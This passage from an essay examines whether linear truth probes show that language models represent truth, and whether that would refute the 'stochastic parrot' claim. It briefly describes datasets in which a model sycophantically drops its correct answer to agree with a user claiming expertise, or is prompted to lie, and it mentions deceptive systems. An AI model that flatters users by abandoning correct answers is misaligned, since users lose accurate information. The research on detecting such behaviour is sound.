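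### Familiar wording and general directions

Another possibility is that the models represent truth only for sentences that resemble their training text, as someone who accepts the parrot claim would expect. To test this, Haller and colleagues changed statements in ways meant to preserve their content, such as adding typos, reordering clauses to sound like Yoda, or translating them into French and Spanish. They used the model's probabilities to measure how unfamiliar each version was. They also trained new probes on the changed statements, so a poor score would mean that the activations no longer separated true from false in a way the probe could find.

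Across more than 2,000 probes and ten models, separation generally declined as the text became less familiar. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the decline was about as steep for questions the model answered correctly as for the full set. The slope varied greatly between models, from −1.53 in Llama 3.1 70B to an almost flat −.07 in Gemma-3 4B. Heavy typos may also stop a model from identifying which city a sentence is about, and then it can't represent whether the sentence is true. The result shows that these representations are fragile, but not that a probe that works on normal text is detecting familiarity.

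Negation did not reduce separation in this study, and Haller and colleagues take this to mean that the problem Levinstein and Herrmann found lay in the trained probe. Bao and colleagues attributed it to the model. Both explanations could be partly right, because a new probe trained only on negated statements can succeed by using a different direction from the one that works on plain statements.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* whether a single direction covers many kinds of truth. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but barely beat chance on two sets about lying, with an AUROC of about .55. In one set, the model sycophantically abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.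 In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected falsehoods and *true* statements counted as lies.

Yet a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that narrow training fails to find it. Liu, Chen and colleagues had also improved generalisation by training on more than 40 datasets in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024). So the failure of narrow probes is weak evidence against a general direction.

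But the joint probe's success isn't straightforward evidence for a direction of truth either. On the set with the dishonest character, the labels are the reverse of the statements' truth values. A probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0 there, but the joint probe scored high, so it must classify false statements as honest when the prompt has asked for falsehoods. That is closer to detecting whether a statement departs from what the user expects than whether it is true.

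Ying and colleagues also changed the activations of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along each direction while it processed 1,024 factual questions. Changes along most domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, but changes along the general direction slightly reduced it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones affect what the model writes. If so, the best evidence that models use a truth direction applies only to limited kinds of truth.

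Probes can also fail on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on single facts about cities still worked on negations and on two facts joined by "and", but did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. Probes trained on arithmetic with one operation also failed on arithmetic with two or three. They tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. In the models they tested, the truth direction seems to separate true from false statements far better when the model can recall the answer than when it has to work it out.

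### Preceding sentences

People judge a statement partly by what they have just learned, so a probe's reading should change when relevant information comes first. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues tested this with school science questions in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024). One question was when New York has its shortest period of daylight, preceded by sentences stating that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. In Llama2-7b, a probe trained without preceding sentences gave answers an average probability of .50 when they stood alone. The average rose to .78 after supporting sentences and fell to .24 after contradicting ones.

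Irrelevant text also shifted the probes' probabilities. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the preceding sentences with random characters, the average shift was about as large as with the real sentences. For probes trained with relevant sentences present, it was roughly half as large. A sound judgement of truth wouldn't change at all, so the probes must be picking up something besides truth. But the size of the shifts caused by relevant sentences strongly suggests that they pick up truth as well.

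Schouten and colleagues also intervened on Llama2-13b by moving the activations for the supporting sentences towards "false". The probe's probability for the conclusion fell by up to about ten percentage points. This is evidence that the model uses the direction when it relates one sentence to another, which Marks and Tegmark could not test by asking the model for a verdict. But Schouten and colleagues measured the effect with the same probe direction they used to intervene, so it doesn't show that the model would write anything different.

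Even a short instruction can change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the direction they found was almost perpendicular to the one for the statements alone. Probes trained without the instruction failed at some layers when tested with it.

### The remaining candidates

The table lists the main candidates for what a truth probe detects. Showing that a probe detects truth itself requires a test whose result would be different if the probe detected any of the other candidates instead.

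| Candidate | Test that separates it from truth | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | Negated statements, where the likelier wording is often false | Probability doesn't explain the accuracy of Marks and Tegmark's probes, but may explain some of their interventions |
| Common belief | Widespread misconceptions | Haller and colleagues' probes beat chance on TruthfulQA, but expert opinion remains a rival |
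| A character's opinion | Prompts with a character whose view is wrong or random | CCS often follows the character; supervised probes did well in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments |
| Truth | Statements on which all three rivals are wrong | None of these studies ran this test; Ying and colleagues' joint probe covers many domains but departs from truth when the prompt asks for lies |

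## Whether a representation of truth would refute the parrot claim

Suppose a linear probe passed the missing test, on statements where likely wording, common belief and the opinions of characters in the prompt all pointed to the wrong answer. Suppose also that moving the activations along the probe's direction changed what the model wrote in general, as well as its answers when asked whether a statement was true. The model would then represent truth and use that representation. Whether this would refute the parrot claim depends on which part of the claim is meant, and on how one interprets the 2021 paper's brief wording.

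### The 2021 wording

Bender and colleagues denied that a language model's text rests on an intent to communicate, a model of the world or a picture of what the reader is thinking. Their reason for all three denials was that neither the training data nor the machine involves sharing thoughts with anyone. This is a good reason to doubt that a model intends to communicate, but a weak reason to deny that it has a model of the world. A program that forecasts the weather from pressure readings can contain a model of the atmosphere without ever having shared a thought with anyone.

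Bender (2024) later gave a different reason in the lecture slides *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, writing that a language model learns only which letters and punctuation are likely to come next. Levinstein and Herrmann had already answered this kind of argument, which they found both in the 2021 passage and in Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). They say it is mistaken because what a system's training rewards doesn't determine how the system earns the reward. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about the companies she buys in order to make it. Similarly, telling truth from falsehood could help a model predict the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add the example of evolution, which selects for reproduction and yet produced people who track the truth,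 at least in some domains some of the time.

This argument shows only that a model might track truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that philosophers have modelled environments in which accurate beliefs bring no advantage, and others in which it is better to have no beliefs at all. Text prediction could in principle be such an environment, so they call the question largely empirical. They also wrote the early criticism of the truth probes, and the 2025 journal version of their paper still makes both points, first rejecting the argument against belief and then criticising the probes.

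If the supposition held, the claim about mechanism would be false on its plain reading. A defender could answer that Bender and colleagues wrote "grounded in" a model of the world, and that a text is grounded only when its author uses it to express what she believes about the world. But the defender would then be turning the claim about mechanism into a second claim about intent, and giving up the idea that nothing inside the system keeps track of the world.

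### "Just by chance"

Bender's remark that correct output is "just by chance" comes from a lecture at Harvey Mudd College on 12 November 2024. According to The Student Life, she added that people might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers at random. In her slides, Bender uses the line to argue against using chatbots for search. She would object even to a chatbot that was always right, because people would lose the chance to refine their question and compare sources.

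The remark is false as a statement about how often models are right, and showing this doesn't require a probe. By 2026, language models had written long mathematical proofs that passed a computer check, which random guessing would almost never achieve. Bender says that people read sense into text, but that can't explain why these proofs passed, because a program checked them.

Bender may have meant something subtler, that correct and incorrect outputs come from the same process, and nothing in that process favours an answer because it is true. A stopped clock, similarly, is sometimes right, but never because of what time it is. High accuracy alone would not contradict this claim. Bender imagines a search chatbot that is right 95 percent of the time, and calls it arguably more dangerous than one that is right half the time.

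A representation of truth would contradict the parrot claim if the model used it when answering. If changing only that representation turned right answers into wrong ones, the right answers would depend on the model representing the truth. Probes could help provide evidence of this dependence, which ordinary accuracy tests do not. Existing interventions give some support for it, but mainly when the prompt asks whether a statement is true.

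### Truth as a summary of text

A defender of the parrot claim could accept the experiments and still describe the truth direction as "probabilistic information" about how words combine. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) offers a similar alternative hypothesis about reasoning, which is that the system models the distribution of word forms and the people testing it interpret this as reasoning. Applied to truth, the hypothesis might be that the direction separates sentences by a fact about text, namely whether other writers tend to repeat them or correct them.

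A statistical summary of text could also represent facts about the world. Levinstein and Herrmann explain why with the idea of a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps predict what people do observe. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 times in 100 tosses, and someone estimates its chance of heads at .7. The estimate is a statistical summary computed only from the tosses, but it also describes a property of the coin, which is why it is useful for predicting the next toss. Much of the text about Paris exists because people went there and described it, so a compact summary of that text may have to include some facts about Paris. Levinstein and Herrmann would find it fairly surprising if language models used no latent variables, since these can save an enormous amount of computation.

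The two descriptions differ where the text is wrong. If every writer repeated the same mistake about a remote island, a model trained on their text would presumably represent the mistake as true. A person who had only read about the island would believe it too. This error would show that the model depends on its sources, which is a much weaker criticism than saying it has no model of the world.

Levinstein and Herrmann admit they have not fully answered the worry about world models. A sceptic could accept that a language model tracks something like truth and still deny that its internal states can be true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann propose identifying which latent variables models use and then asking whether these amount to a model of the world, which would take philosophical work as well as experiments.

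Bender's encyclopedia article also helps explain why evidence from inside models matters. It discusses the sentence "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence". A translator into French has to know who "they" are, because the pronoun for the police differs from the usual one for the protestors. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" refers to the protestors instead. Bender says surface patterns in text can approximate this, but the general case requires understanding the meaning and knowing something about society. On that view, a correct translation is weak evidence of understanding, since surface patterns might have produced it. She also writes that claims about a system's capabilities are unsupported without a theory of how it produces the expected outputs more often than chance. A truth direction that changes a model's answers is a small part of such a theory.

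### When a representation counts as a belief

Even a direction that passed every test might be too crude to count as representing anything. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling a representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy: the statements that the representation marks as true should mostly be true, on subjects we would expect the model to know about. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. The interpreter starts with simple subjects, such as whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, before moving on to harder ones, such as monetary policy.

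Accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe has found what a model believes, as an example in Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper illustrates. A man forecasts stock prices using only the advice of his uncle, who is always wrong. He does well by predicting the opposite of whatever his uncle says, but his forecasts are not what his uncle believes. A probe trained on labels could use a model's internal states in the same way.

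This is why the criteria include use, which requires the model to rely on the representation as a thinker relies on a belief. Use is easy to check for grammar. If researchers change a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely as the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein say use is harder to check for belief, because what a system does with a belief depends on its goals. An honest system and a deceptive one would both do better with accurate beliefs, but they would write very different things.

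Coherence requires that readings for different sentences fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading, and a method that works on two sentences should also work when "and" joins them. Schouten and colleagues apply the same standard when they say that a probe with incoherent readings has failed to reveal a belief. Uniformity requires that one way of reading the representation work for cities, numbers and any other subject. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this requirement partly practical, because a model that stored truth differently for every subject might still track it in some sense, but people would not know where to look. They add that better methods could find a more complicated pattern that still works across subjects.

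Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the activations that pass from layer to layer, and also on single attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy. Moving the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behavior, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data gave directions that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single heads.

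This is the most direct evidence so far that a truth representation can be more than a pattern that a probe happens to find. But the moderate coherence is a real weakness, because someone who thinks the probes respond to wording would expect readings to change with the wording. It also matters whether the model uses the uniform direction. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, the direction that covered the most kinds of truth slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers.

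Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some philosophical theories, such as minimal functionalism, which counts a state as a belief if it plays the basic role of a belief. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly argues that a state meeting a lean, functional definition of belief is a genuine mental state, even if it lacks the experience or the rich connections that human beliefs have. Many philosophers will require more than this for a state to count as a belief. But refuting the claim about mechanism doesn't require settling what a belief is, because the claim is that language models have no model of the world at all.

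### Truth without meaning

Herrmann and Levinstein say that their criteria cover how beliefs track truth and guide action. They set aside communicative intent, reference and how symbols connect to the world, which are the subject of the claim about meaning. A model could therefore satisfy all four criteria, and the claim about meaning could still be true.

For Bender and Koller, understanding a sentence means working out what someone intends to convey with it. Knowing that the sentence is true is not nearly enough. Suppose someone marks every sentence in a Finnish newspaper as true or false. A reader who knows no Finnish could study the marks and might, with enough newspapers, learn to predict them for new sentences. She could then separate true sentences from false ones fairly well without knowing what any of them was about.

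Bender's later statements put even more weight on intent. She writes in her encyclopedia article that a reader makes sense of a text by considering what the author knows and what the two of them share, and then asking what the author must have been trying to say. OpenAI's Sam Altman had posted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender replied to this kind of retort in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, from December 2024. She said that people do reuse one another's phrases, but "because they're meaningful to us" and because they want to communicate. A truth direction is not evidence that a model wants to communicate.

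A defender of the parrot claim can add that the researchers supplied the word "true". Supervised probes learn it from labels, and although CCS doesn't use labels, Burns and colleagues still needed the right answers to know which end of the direction was which. On this view, the model only divides sentences into two groups, and people who know about the world have to say what the division is. An intervention that makes the model answer "TRUE" only changes which word it produces. The fact that the division matches the facts is weak evidence against this view, because the contents of an encyclopedia match them too. Shanahan makes this comparison in a passage that Levinstein and Herrmann quote. Wikipedia contains the information that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but we would be speaking figuratively if we said that Wikipedia *knew* this.

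The fact that researchers supply a probe's labels is weak evidence that the model understands nothing. Herrmann and Levinstein compare a probe to a brain scan that shows whether a person believes a claim. Researchers would have to supply labels for the scan too, and nobody would infer from this that the person understood nothing. The encyclopedia is also a poor comparison for a model that uses its truth representation, since an encyclopedia doesn't use its sentences for anything. The argument from the Finnish newspaper is much harder to answer, because any answer has to explain how a system trained on text could connect words to the things they are about.

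One answer appeals to structure. Herrmann and Levinstein cite strong evidence that language models represent colours and spatial relations. If a model arranges colour words roughly as people perceive the colours, with orange between red and yellow, it has learned something about colour from text alone. But the arrangement doesn't determine which word refers to which shade, because every word could move one place around a colour wheel and still have the same words as neighbours. Human colour perception isn't perfectly symmetrical, so a detailed enough structure might fit it in only one way, though that is a demanding requirement.

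Other replies deny that a model must itself have connected its words to the world. As Herrmann and Levinstein summarise the debate, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) use externalist theories of language to argue that models can refer to things. On these theories, what a word refers to depends partly on its history among other speakers. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because she got the word from people who can. A model likewise got "Paris" from people who used it for the city. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) instead argue that meaning lies in the roles concepts play in relation to one another, so no connection to the outside world is needed.

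If the externalists are right, a model's words could refer whether or not the model had a truth direction. On the conceptual role theory, a concept's role presumably includes which sentences the system accepts and what it infers from them, so a truth representation would be part of the evidence about whether the model's words have meaning. But both replies rely on accounts of meaning that Bender and Koller don't share, and no experiment on activations can decide which account is right.

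The claim about meaning also covers fewer systems than people often assume, because it concerns training on word forms alone. Developers now usually train chatbots further on people's ratings of their answers, which Bender's slides also mention. Bender and Koller allowed that labels for the relation between two sentences could teach a system some meaning. A low rating given because an answer is false looks like a similar kind of signal, though a weak one. The original argument therefore doesn't straightforwardly apply to such a chatbot, but a truth direction in one also can't show what text alone can teach.

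The claim about meaning, even if accepted in full, is not by itself a good reason to dismiss the risks of AI. A program that finds flaws in software or misleads people can do harm whether or not it understands its words, so dismissing the risks requires a further argument about what such systems can do. Bender doesn't treat a lack of understanding as a sign of safety, and her 2026 article calls for "severe" testing of any such system before anyone uses it.
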